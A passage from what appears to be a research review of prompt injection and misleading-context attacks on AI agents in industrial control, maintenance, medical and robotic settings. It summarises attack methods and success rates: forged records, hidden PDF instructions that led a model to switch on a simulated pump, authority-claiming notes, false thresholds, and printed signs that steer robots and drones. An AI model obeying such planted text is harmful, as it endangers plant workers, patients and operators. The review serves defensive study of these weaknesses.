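In an instruction attack, x acts as part of the task instead. In a data attack, for example, a comment on a website might contain text that looks like a second comment from someone else. The software treats it as one comment, but the model may treat it as two and attribute the second to the person falsely named.

The team tested an agent based on GPT-5.2 on simulated office and banking tasks, with no added defence. Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks, and planted data in 49.1% of 108. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the instruction attacks came from an existing public benchmark that developers may have trained their models to resist, while the data attacks were new.

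All six models the team tested had this weakness. They returned the attacker's data in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases when answering questions about structured records, and in 33.3% to 100.0% of cases with simplified web pages. A complete forged record worked much better than a few stray fields, which succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0% of cases. As in the log studies, injected material worked best when it resembled the data around it.

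Choi and colleagues also made these attacks work on six real products, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, agents that write and run software. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports. Some of the agents asked the user for approval first, but this didn't reliably help because the explanation they showed the user was based on the same forged data.

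None of the tests involved a plant. But maintenance agents receive structured records in which trusted fields, such as a meter's name and value, may appear beside text that somebody typed. If a model mistook part of a comment for a separate meter reading, it would accept a number that no sensor had produced. A residual test on the stored measurements could not catch the error, because the false number would exist only in the comment. It is not known whether models make this mistake with maintenance data, but it would be fairly easy to test.

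### Closer to the control room

How far these results apply to industrial plants will depend on what companies connect to their agents. A slide in *AI Security, Exploring DevOps use cases with an eye for security* (2026), by the industrial software company AVEVA, sketches one possible future design that connects an agent to a historian. The agent would at first get measured values, and later also alarms, events and types of equipment. The design also includes tools that read the log files of the Windows computer involved. The log studies would apply directly to these computer logs, which the agent would read alongside the plant data.

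*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is the controlled study closest to a control room. It simulated a nuclear power plant run by a team of five AI operators, including a senior reactor operator and an independent safety adviser. The attacker could send messages posing as a regulator, a manager or an equipment supplier, or speak through a compromised assistant. Each attack could last up to ten messages, and the attacker saw some of the effects after each one.

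An attack succeeded only if the simulated plant lost one of six critical safety functions. The simulator tracked these functions, so no language model had to judge the outcome, which made the measure of harm unusually clear. When the team replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models, between 8.7% and 12.1% succeeded, depending on the model. Fifty attacks worked on at least one model, but none worked on all four.

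Replayed attacks may understate the danger. When the attacking model wrote new messages for each team, its attacks had a success rate of 23.7% against GPT-5.4 mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5, although these rates come from a different set of sessions than the replayed attacks.

Some attacks tried to get the operators to silence an alarm they must never silence. With new messages, the plant lost a safety function in 17.2% of these sessions with GPT-5.4 mini and 42.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the replays, the rate ranged from 0 to 10% across the four models, with only 20 sessions per model. These figures count lost safety functions, not silenced alarms, so the operators may have silenced the alarm more or less often.

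Lee and colleagues describe their simulator as abstract and text-only, and they ran each model with a single random seed. About half of the sessions began in an accident, in which the plant might lose a safety function even without an attack, and the headline rates include no comparison with attack-free sessions. The hostile text also arrived as messages to the operators. The study therefore provides considerable evidence about whether AI operators give in to pressure, but little about whether a false alarm or display would deceive them.

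### Operator screens

There appears to be no controlled study of an AI agent reading an industrial operator screen that contains planted text. The gap seems to extend to other industrial material, since *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) found no literature that directly examines injection attacks on industrial documents.

*A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) covers experiments with agents that operate an ordinary computer by looking at its screen. The attackers put instructions into the text of a page or window, sometimes in small print that a person would skip, and some also altered the image itself.

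An agent that reads an HMI from a screenshot would process it in much the same way as a screenshot of a web page, so it probably has the same basic weakness. Attackers would have fewer opportunities to exploit it, because adding text to an HMI normally takes a login, while a web page shows text from advertisers, reviewers and other strangers.

Two demonstrations from 2025 involved a SCADA application, but the planted text came from outside it. In the first, described in July in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, the security blogger veganmosfet connected Claude Sonnet 4 to a mock-up of Siemens' WinCC, a widely used SCADA system. The user asked the model to summarise a PDF attached to an email, which contained an instruction that a human reader could not see. The model wrote the summary and then switched on a pump in the mock-up.

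The software would normally have asked the user to approve the command, but in this scenario the engineer had grown tired of such requests and chosen to accept them all. The damaged machines the post also describes are fictional, because there was no real pump.

In November the blogger veganmosfet tried the idea again on six models, this time with a web page as the source. *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* reports that all six switched on the simulated pump, even though the standing instructions told the agent to prefer safe, read-only commands and the control tool's description warned that it operated real industrial equipment. The agent had no approval step. One text worked on the four open models, which ranged from 4 billion to 230 billion parameters. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a different text, and GPT-5 took noticeably more effort.

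The posts describe single successes without the number of failed attempts, so they give no attack success rate. They do show that the attack is possible. The route is worrying because an attacker doesn't need to alter a log or a screen if the same agent also reads the engineer's email. For this reason, veganmosfet advises against giving such agents any ability to change values in a SCADA system.

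The demonstrations provide even less evidence about screens than their subject suggests. In the November version, the agent received plant data as a list of names and values through a software connection and never looked at a display. An agent connected this way would miss a planted comment visible only on the screen, while one that worked from screenshots might read it. Either might miss a false pump speed, and none of these studies tested how an agent responds when a measurement itself is false.

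## Experiments with maintenance notes and technical records

Maintenance notes are free text, so they give an attacker more room than alarm logs do. An honest technician's mistake can cause much the same problem for the agent. Two 2026 experiments cover these cases, one with hostile text in industrial documents and the other with mistaken advice about machine faults.

### Planted text in work orders

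In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards had language models turn industrial documents into structured records. One of the six tasks was to write a maintenance work order from sensor logs and technicians' notes. The others covered product data, chemical hazards, supplier offers, quality inspections and customs forms.

The planted text was meant to make the model override its instructions, omit or falsify content, break the required format or leak confidential information. Half of the attacks appeared at a random place in the document, and half at the end of the prompt itself.

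Across five models, 1,953 of 3,000 attacks (65.1%) succeeded. Falsification worked best in every task, with success rates from 74% in procurement to 97% in maintenance. Attempts to make the models omit information from a maintenance work order succeeded only 27% of the time.

Watson and colleagues suggest that falsification works because it looks like a normal request. The attacker tells the model that some information is wrong and needs changing, as people often do. This is still an injected instruction, but it is close to misleading context, much like the plausible diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in server logs.

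Attack success rates ranged from 89.7% against Qwen2.5 7B to 10.7% against Claude Sonnet. The rates were 85.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, 83.8% for Mistral 7B and 55.8% for GPT-4o. Claude resisted nearly all attacks except falsification, which succeeded 45% of the time against it and 100% against GPT-4o. Override attempts never worked on Claude, and attempts to make it break the format, leak information or leave things out succeeded 1%, 2% and 5% of the time, respectively.

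Claude probably did much worse than 45% in the maintenance task. The published rates are consistent with an even split of the trials, which would mean 100 falsification attempts per task, 20 of them against each model. If only three of the 100 maintenance attempts failed, at least 17 of the 20 against Claude succeeded.

Claude sometimes warned about the planted text. In one procurement task it reported an attempt to change a quoted price and used the real price. In another case it flagged a suspicious confidential section but repeated the secret reference number in its warning.

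There are several reasons not to apply these rates directly to a plant:

- Someone who can only write notes cannot reach the end of the prompt. Attacks inside the document succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for those in the prompt.
- The documents were synthetic, with five per task. Language models wrote them and the researchers edited them by hand.
- Software counted successes by searching the output for marker text, which can overcount them, as in the SEP test.
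- Nobody checked whether the records were correct when there was no attack, so the rate of ordinary mistakes is unknown.

The paper also calls its most robust model Claude 4.6 Sonnet in the set-up but Claude Sonnet 5 in the results. These are different models, so it is unclear which one the 10.7% refers to. The paper also describes three versions of each attack, which would give 4,500 trials rather than 3,000. The difference between falsification and the other attacks is large enough that these problems probably don't explain it, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

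### Wrong advice without an attacker

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, studied advice that was wrong but not hostile. Seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, read a summary of a machine's measurements and chose a diagnosis from a fixed list. Kim gave each model three prompts per case. The first contained only the measurements, the second repeated the first exactly, and the third added one sentence giving an outside diagnosis.

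The repeat serves as the comparison without advice, since answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Let y be the true diagnosis, z₀ the model's first answer, z_r its answer to the repeat and z_a its answer after the advice. The measure of harmful switching is

H_adj = P(z_a ≠ y | z₀ = y) − P(z_r ≠ y | z₀ = y)

Both terms cover only cases that the model got right at first. For example, suppose a model gets 100 cases right at first, then gets 5 of them wrong on the repeat and 25 of them wrong after bad advice. H_adj is then 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, so the advice overturned about 20% of the correct answers.

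The main test used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 and that researchers use to test fault detection. The models received summaries of 52 process variables from 150 runs and had to distinguish normal operation from five faults. The outside diagnosis came from an ordinary statistical classifier, which Kim calls the specialist and trained on other runs of the same simulator. It misdiagnosed 25 of the 150 runs.

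The models averaged 64.67% accuracy on their own and 77.43% with the specialist's diagnosis. The specialist alone scored 83.33%, which is 5.9 percentage points higher than the models with the diagnosis (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0), so the plant would have done better to use the specialist alone. Always choosing the correct source when at least one was right would have given 92.76%.

Most of the lost accuracy came from models ignoring correct advice. In 295 cases, counting each model's answer to each run separately, the model was wrong at first and the specialist was right. The models still gave a wrong answer in 140 of these (47.5%), which Kim calls missed corrections. In another 99 cases, the model was right at first and the specialist was wrong. The models gave up their correct answer in 15 of these (15.2%), which Kim calls harmful acceptances. The repeat calls never produced the specialist's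 wrong answer in these 99 cases, so the switches were probably not random.

The 15.2% figure is weak evidence about attacks meant to hide a fault. In 94 of the 99 cases, the specialist had reported a fault in a plant that was running normally. An attacker who wanted a worn bearing to go unnoticed would instead plant a false all-clear, and the test contained hardly any of those.

Kim also ran a small test with real data from a commercial tool that etches metal layers on semiconductor wafers. Three models each diagnosed 20 wafers and were right in 23 of the 60 cases. Kim then gave them a wrong diagnosis attributed to a process engineer, which overturned six of the 23 correct diagnoses. None of the six changed on the repeat. The six cases came from only four wafers, so the test shows that the problem can occur with real equipment data but doesn't give a reliable rate.

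### Gullibility and ignoring good advice

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to trust advice too readily. Kim tried this on the simulated plant, telling the models that both sources could be wrong and that they should choose the diagnosis better supported by the evidence, without automatically deferring to either source. In a further test, Kim also showed each model its own earlier diagnosis.

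| What the model received besides the measurements | Accuracy | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| The same, with the instruction not to defer | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| The same, with the instruction and its own earlier diagnosis | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |

With the instruction, the models kept nine more correct answers but missed 21 more corrections. The fall in accuracy is small enough that it could be due to chance. Showing the models their own earlier answer stopped every harmful acceptance, so this version would rank as the safest on a test that counted only those. But the models then missed nearly three quarters of the corrections, and accuracy fell further, by too much to be explained by chance.

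Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is wrong. The instruction cut harmful acceptances by about 9 percentage points and raised missed corrections by about 7. If both errors cost the same, it would break even when the advice was wrong in about 44% of such disagreements, compared with 25% in Kim's test. A plant with mostly honest and competent technicians would therefore probably lose by making its agent more suspicious, while a plant under sustained attack might gain. However, the two errors rarely cost the same, since an unnecessary inspection is usually much cheaper than a failed pump.

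Some models deferred to the specialist far more often than others. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 useful corrections but kept only 3 of 12 correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its correct answers but accepted none of 15 useful corrections. Their final accuracies were nearly equal, at 84.0% and 83.3%, because the specialist was usually right and Opus alone was already as accurate as the specialist. Accuracy in normal operation would not show that Sonnet could be much easier to mislead.

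Kim acknowledges that the models may have discounted the specialist's diagnosis because the prompt described it as a prior and not as physical evidence. But the result also held with another type of classifier. That classifier scored 84.0% alone, and the models reached 78.2% with its diagnoses.

### Evidence that fits the fault

Better evidence may make a model less likely to follow a wrong note. Kim tested this on bearing vibration recordings from Case Western Reserve University. Damage to a bearing's outer ring and damage to its inner ring produce pulses at different frequencies, which engineers can calculate from the bearing's shape and speed. One version of the evidence gave only a general summary of the vibration. The other added the expected frequencies, the strength of the vibration near them and the fault that each one indicates.

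Kim deliberately chose wrong diagnoses and attributed them to an engineer who had inspected the equipment. Of Kim's tests, this is probably the closest to a false note from a technician about a pump. With the general summary, the average H_adj was 0.341, so one sentence that gave no reasons overturned about a third of the correct diagnoses. With the fuller evidence, the average was 0.095.

Kim compared only cases that a model had diagnosed correctly with both versions, so the improvement is not simply due to more correct diagnoses. This left 14 to 36 cases per model, so the figures for individual models are rough. Six of the seven models improved, five of them clearly, while GLM-5.3 did not change.

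The simulated plant showed no such benefit. H_adj was 0.107 with the ordinary summary and 0.124 when Kim grouped the measurements by part of the plant, a difference that could easily be chance. Unlike the bearing evidence, the grouping added no new information, so the benefit may come from physical information about the fault rather than a tidier layout.

Better evidence can also reduce missed faults while increasing false alarms. On another set of bearing recordings, XJTU-SY, before the models received any advice, the fuller version reduced the share of faulty bearings that they called healthy from 48.3% to 0.6%. It also raised the share of healthy bearings that they called faulty from 26.1% to 87.5%. An agent with such evidence might be hard to talk out of reporting a real fault, but its technicians would spend much of their time inspecting healthy machines.

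None of the five models that Kim tested on the Case Western recordings showed a reliable reduction in harmful switching at a higher reasoning setting.

### False notes in hospital records

Kim's advice was a single line without reasons. A real note can include reasons, a citation to a rule and a senior engineer's name. Medical researchers have studied these features in more detail. Hospital notes resemble maintenance notes because professionals use both to record what they saw, what they think caused it and what they did. The percentages from the medical studies will not apply to pumps, but the features that make a false note convincing may well be the same.

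In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) let GPT-4o answer multiple-choice medical questions, then told it that a different answer was correct. Some messages mentioned the speaker's professional authority, some included an explanation and some had both. Explanations had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o itself had written the explanations for wrong answers in advance, to sound plausible.

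| Content of the message | Correct answers overturned by a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers fixed by a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer only | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| With professional authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| With an explanation | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| With both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

An agent that ignored explanations would be harder to fool but would also lose most of the useful corrections, the same trade-off that Kim found. Zhu and colleagues conclude that making AI harder to persuade is not the solution.

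Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than GPT-4o, also changed its answers when Zhu and colleagues told it that a physician had been right and it had been wrong in all nine earlier cases. The physician's wrong suggestions then overturned 11.1% of its correct answers, up from 1.6% with no stated record, while correct suggestions fixed 69.5% of its wrong answers, up from 32.2%. The model never saw the earlier cases, so the claim was its only evidence about them.

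The supposed author of a text can also affect how models respond to it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models the details of 1,035 medical cases and asked for a diagnosis. They then presented the same wrong diagnosis as the opinion of either experienced clinicians or neighbours without medical training. Every model ended up less accurate after the clinicians' version, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. In a stricter check with GPT-5-mini, they changed only the description of the source, and accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours.

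The models could also say that they did not know, but when they abandoned a correct diagnosis, they more often replaced it with a wrong one. MedGemma 27B, a medical model, switched to a wrong diagnosis 320 times and declined to answer 77 times. If maintenance agents behave the same way, a false note under a senior engineer's name would do more damage than one from an unknown contractor, and the agent would often give no sign of doubt.

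Models also give a claim more weight when several people agree on it. Fang and colleagues told GPT-5-mini about panels of five clinicians who disagreed about a diagnosis. The model was right 62.4% of the time when one clinician supported the correct diagnosis and 90.0% when four did, although the medical evidence stayed the same. Relying on agreement is reasonable if the clinicians reached their opinions independently, but maintenance notes can't safely be assumed to be independent of each other.

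All of these tests used questions or case descriptions written for research. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar and colleagues added one false recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge letters. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of a letter that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which several models accepted. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the 20 models accepted the false recommendations in 46.1% of cases, compared with 8.9% for false health claims from Reddit.

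The gap may not come entirely from the professional style of the letters. The Reddit claims were common health myths, and the models' training data may have included many corrections of them. The models were also fairly old. *Large language models and misinformation*, a comment from *The Lancet* republished by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, notes that the study did not measure effects on patients.

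*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of false statement more directly. The study took 10,932 medical questions and added to each a single false sentence supporting a wrong answer. Average accuracy across 11 model set-ups fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models gave wrong answers to 51.5% of the questions they had originally got right. The study had no repeat call like Kim's, so some of these changes may be random. But in most of them the model switched to the exact answer that the false sentence supported, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

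False statements overturned 69.5% of correct answers when they appeared to come from a guideline, discharge note or standard procedure, 65.2% when they were stated plainly with no source, and 18.5% when they were attributed to the patient. Having an impressive source may therefore matter less than not having an obviously unreliable one. This is a concern for maintenance records, because their notes usually state things as plain fact.

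The effect also depended on the kind of falsehood. Invented exceptions to a rule overturned 64.1% of correct answers, and false thresholds or reference values overturned 60.9%, while irrelevant but eye-catching details overturned only 20.9%. A maintenance agent also depends heavily on thresholds, such as the vibration limit for a pump, and it may have no second copy of the limit to check against.

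The damage was much smaller when the models also saw a true sentence. When Zhou and colleagues supplied one supporting the correct answer, along with a false sentence for each wrong answer, the models lost 18.7% of their correct answers. A false repair report might likewise do less harm beside accurate vibration readings. However, the true sentence directly supported the correct answer, whereas an agent has to work out what a vibration reading means.

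In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested hostile text on a working application that writes medical reports. The text was planted in the free-text fields of patient records or in stored X-ray records that the application retrieved. Kearns then redesigned the application to limit the data and tools each agent could reach, which lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 25% for the free-text fields and from 31% to 10% for the X-ray records.

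The redesign stopped almost all attacks with aims outside the report, such as revealing patient data. Of the 35 attacks that still succeeded, 32 changed the Covid-19 diagnosis in the report. Limiting an agent's access does little to prevent such changes, because writing the diagnosis is the agent's job. A maintenance agent that may only recommend repairs would have the same weakness.

No published experiment seems to have put a detailed false repair report into a real maintenance history and measured what an agent then recommends. Such a report might contain inconsistencies, such as a repair dated before the spare part arrived, but agents may not be good at noticing them. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (2025) found that agents correcting errors in vehicle maintenance logs had trouble with inconsistent dates and with comparisons between tables.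 Nobody had planted those errors to deceive the agents, and the study had not yet tested authentic industry logs.

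## Experiments with printed signs and labels

Writing a maintenance note normally takes a login, but anyone who can walk up to a machine can stick a label on it. Researchers have tested how such text affects drones, vehicles, household robots and smart glasses, mostly in simulators or on photographs. None of these systems was inspecting an industrial plant, but they run on general-purpose vision-language models, and an inspection robot would probably use a similar one.

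### Why models take in written words

A vision-language model in an inspection robot has to read a pump's nameplate to look up the right vibration limit, and one in a driving system has to read road signs. But the image does not indicate which words the model should rely on. The encoder processes image patches that contain printed words the same way as any other patches, so the words become part of the input the model bases its answer on.

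Researchers first studied this weakness in CLIP, a model from 2021 that matches pictures with descriptions. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, explain how it works. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Its developers trained both on 400 million pictures with captions from the web, so that a picture and its own caption would get similar lists of numbers. To classify a new picture, CLIP compares it with a short description of each possible object:

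s_k = (u · v_k) / (‖u‖ ‖v_k‖)

Here u is the list of numbers for the picture and v_k is the list for description k. The score s_k is their cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely the two lists point in the same direction. CLIP chooses the description with the highest score. Words visible in the picture can also raise the score of a description that contains them, even if the object looks quite different.

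Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a handwritten label could make CLIP classify an object as whatever was written on the label. Researchers call this a typographic attack. Later work traced it to particular components in the last layers of CLIP's image encoder, which pass information about written words on to the final comparison between image and text. In the SCAM benchmark, handwritten labels on photographed objects reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percentage points on average, with drops for individual models ranging from about 3 to 66 points.

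*QuISE* (2026) describes how the attacks then spread to models that write text. In 2024 researchers had a vision-language model compose the misleading words, and in 2025 others produced words that suited the surrounding scene. Researchers also found that text in a picture could act as an instruction. Some models followed harmful requests shown as images even though safety training had taught them to refuse the same requests when typed. A wrong answer about a picture is fairly harmless on its own, but it becomes more dangerous when the model is connected to a robot.

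### A robot that fetches the label

Iranmanesh and Liu tested a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it elsewhere. The attacker added a sticker printed with the object's name. The sticker gave misleading context rather than an instruction, like a nameplate with the wrong rated speed.

Even without an attack, the robot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks. In another 49, it failed at the last step, putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the attack on these 59 tasks because the robot had already found and carried the right object in them. With the sticker present, it picked up the wrong thing in 40 of the 59 (67.8%). In 37 cases it took the sticker itself, and in the other three it took an object in front of the sticker, which was a knife each time.

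The robot accepted an object as its target when CLIP's score reached 0.28. Genuine targets scored 0.28 to 0.30 and other objects 0.17 to 0.25, so the threshold worked well without an attack. But the sticker scored about as high as a genuine target, so no threshold could accept one and reject the other. Similarly, a stricter residual test would not have helped against the false thermometer readings that agreed with each other.

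The robot's mistakes also persisted, because it stored each object's name on a map of the room and did not check the names again. In several runs it saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds, and then went back to fetch it, relying only on the map. An inspection robot that records what it reads in an equipment register could cause a similar problem, since the error would remain after somebody removed the label.

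The 67.8% figure is for a robot that Iranmanesh and Liu had modified. Its original object-recognition program does not respond to written words, and they added CLIP to represent other robots that use it. They had first confirmed the weakness in an existing navigation agent built on CLIP.

### Drones and a robotic car

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs on models that choose actions. The models had to pick a roof for a drone's emergency landing, decide what a car should do next, or find a particular police car from the air. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the robot's task and standing instructions and could try out signs on the same model beforehand. Software searched for signs that worked across many pictures of a scene.

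The table shows results for pictures that the search had not used. The models were GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model.

| Task | Model | Attacker's choice without a sign | Attacker's choice with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking a car | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 91.0% |
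| Tracking a car | InternVL | 15.0% | 66.5% |

In the driving task, InternVL made the attacker's choice about half the time with the sign, but it also did so by mistake a third of the time without it. The sign therefore added only about 18 percentage points.

Burbano and colleagues call all of these attacks prompt injection, but only the driving signs had orders on them. The landing sign had a false claim about a roof, and the tracking sign had a false name for an ordinary car. This report classifies those two as misleading context, and they worked about as well on GPT-4o as the orders did.

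In another version of the landing task, the model's choices controlled a simulated drone in flight. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it landed there in 92% of runs. In one explanation, the model preferred the roof with a written assurance of safety because the clear roof looked empty but had no such assurance.

The team then tested printed signs with a real vehicle, a small robotic car driving in the corridors of a university building (UC Santa Cruz, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*). Another vehicle stood in its way, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, GPT-4o generated a command to proceed in 4.28% of cases. This rose to 87.76% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.50% with a sign standing nearby. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.40% to 54.29% with a sign on the other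 vehicle and 42.14% with one nearby.

These rates come from photographs taken with the car's camera, so they count dangerous commands, not collisions. For the comparison without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that carried the signs, so the results don't show how the models would have reacted to the same objects with harmless text. However, a harmless sign seems unlikely to explain a rise of more than 80 percentage points.

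In one answer, GPT-4o described the vehicle ahead and said that moving forward could cause a collision, but then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. The sign gave an order, but the model treated it as evidence about the road, so injected instructions are harder to distinguish from misleading context in practice than in the pump example. An inspection agent that reasoned this way could describe an oil leak correctly and still approve the pump because of a label beside it.

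An improvised sign would probably work less well than these. The full method reached 72.8% with GPT-4o on the landing pictures used for the search. Well-chosen words in plain black and white reached 25.5%, and poorly chosen words with a carefully chosen appearance reached 6.3%. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the team's leaders, told the university that researchers do not yet understand why these models respond as they do.

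### Noticing a note and deferring to it

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, used ordinary printed notes without tuning them with software. They photographed the workspace of a robot arm that sorts plastic fruit and vegetables into coloured baskets. Each model received one photograph and a command to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket, and returned a plan, which the arm did not carry out.

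The team wrote 20 hostile notes and one harmless greeting as a control. It ran every combination of these 21 notes, three workspace arrangements, three wordings of the command and three models ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack succeeded if the model chose the object and basket that the note's author wanted.

The hostile notes succeeded 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. With the harmless note, the rate was 0% for all three. The harmless note is a better control than an empty table because it shows that a note's presence alone does not disturb the models. The ten repetitions were probably nearly identical, since the team used the setting that removes most randomness. Each model's 1,800 attack trials therefore provide much less evidence than 1,800 independent trials would.

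The averages hide large differences between kinds of note:

- Notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels never succeeded.
- Notes that claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command, and in 6% to 13% with Qwen.
- Notes that contradicted the command succeeded in 20% to 47% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, and in 5% to 9% with Qwen.
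- Notes that changed the sorting rule worked only when the command itself had spelled out a rule. They then succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o, 38% with Gemini and 6% with Qwen.

The last result is surprising because a more detailed command would seem to protect the robot. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that when a command states a rule, a note can replace that rule. Maintenance agents often work from stated rules, such as a vibration limit above which a pump needs service, so a note giving a false new limit may mislead them.

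The models also had to explain their choices, and the team searched these explanations for references to the note. Nearly every successful attack (99.9%) came with an explanation that mentioned it. This allowed the team to split the success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model obeys, given that it mentions the note)

| Model | Mentioned the note | Obeyed it when mentioned | Success rate |
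|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The attacks succeeded at similar rates against GPT-4o and Gemini, but for different reasons. GPT-4o mentioned fewer notes but usually obeyed those it mentioned, while Gemini mentioned more and rejected many of them. GPT-4o's apparent resistance might therefore disappear in a task that requires reading. If it noticed every note and obeyed at the same rate, the attacks would succeed about 77% of the time. The true figure could be lower, because the notes it mentioned may have been the more persuasive ones.

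The explanations are imperfect evidence of what a model noticed. A model could read a note, dismiss it and leave it out of a brief explanation, and the team would count the note as unnoticed. The reply format also put the explanation after the choice, so the model may have produced it to justify that choice. Samarakoon and colleagues also tested simple mitigations, which they warn may hinder robots that have to read labels for their work.

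### Signs for an unknown question

The attackers in Burbano's and Samarakoon's experiments knew roughly what the robot had to do. Someone who leaves a note in an industrial plant may not know what an engineer will later ask the inspection robot. Ling, Hu and colleagues studied this harder case in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (January 2026). They selected signs in advance, without access to the user's request, and tested them on ten models in two simulators, one of a city and one of indoor spaces. The models answered questions, planned tasks or gave directions.

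The attack succeeded at least 70% of the time in 47 of the 60 combinations of model, task and simulator. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16% to 35%, and Ling and colleagues suggest that it may be worse at reading text in pictures. When six of the models steered a real vehicle from its camera images, the attack succeeded 80% to 98% of the time.

An attack counted as successful if a chosen word appeared in the model's output. Like the SEP test, this measure can overcount successes, because a model may repeat the word without following the sign's instruction. This error is less likely with the vehicle, which could choose from only six actions, but it might have chosen the attacker's action for reasons unrelated to the sign.

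The attack depended on the vehicle's camera having a clear view of the sign. With GPT-4o, the success rate fell from 93% at 1 metre to 36% at 5 metres, and from 93% when the camera faced the sign to 12% at an angle of 60 degrees. At that angle, the rate fell to 31% or less for all six models. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes in viewpoint, but their figures support this only for smaller angles.

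In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect of distance with smart glasses. They printed hostile text, placed it in real rooms and took more than 200 photographs through the glasses. Twelve models then answered questions a wearer might ask, such as whether the way ahead was safe.

| Model | Success rate at 1 metre | Success rate at 2.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 28.6% |
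| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The size of the largest effects in this study is uncertain. Its summary gives a maximum of 60% for real-world tests, but its detailed results include 100% for Qwen3-VL-235B on three of the six tasks, and the paper does not explain the difference.

Distance probably offers little protection during an inspection round, because a robot close enough to read a pressure gauge or a nameplate can also read a note of similar size beside it. A drone flying over a plant would be harder to attack with a small label.

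Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, tested whether text could make a model misidentify a whole place, for example by calling a residential street a library. In virtual offices, homes and streets, their method succeeded in 57.5% to 66.5% of cases overall, depending on the models and the camera's route. When they wrote the text on real objects in three real settings, the attack succeeded 52.3% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 55.8% with GPT-4o mini. The 216 real images included blurred, cropped and otherwise altered copies of the same photographs, so the test used fewer than 216 distinct photographs.

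The study scored answers more carefully than a word search would, using another model to sort each answer into one of four groups: it obeyed the text, described the scene in the way the text suggested, merely reported the text, or showed no effect. Only the first two counted as successful attacks. The tested models only described scenes, so the study can't show what a robot would have done next.

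Li and Chen's signs openly told the model to disregard its instructions. Such phrasings rarely or never worked in the experiments with logs. The models and tasks were different, so the gap may have several causes. One may be that developers have trained models to distrust these phrases more in typed text than in pictures.

### Harmful orders and robots that share a model

*The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for that possibility. Its benchmark contains 3,957 harmful instructions telling simulated household robots to do things such as damage objects or hurt living creatures. In the main comparison, a plain harmful instruction succeeded 29% of the time when the attacker gave it to the model directly. The success rate was 57% when the instruction appeared as text in the scene, and 75% after software had refined the wording.

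The refined text succeeded 75% of the time against Qwen3-VL, 59% against GPT-4o, 56% against Gemini 2.0, 32% against DeepSeek-VL2, 30% against GLM-4.5 and 21% against Claude 3.5. GPT-4o also judged whether each reply was harmful.

The test was easier for the attacker than a real attack would be in two ways. The researchers laid the text over the simulator's pictures, so bad lighting, blur and awkward angles didn't make it harder to read. The robot also had no task from its user in these trials, so the text was its only instruction, whereas an inspection robot on its rounds would usually have a competing one.

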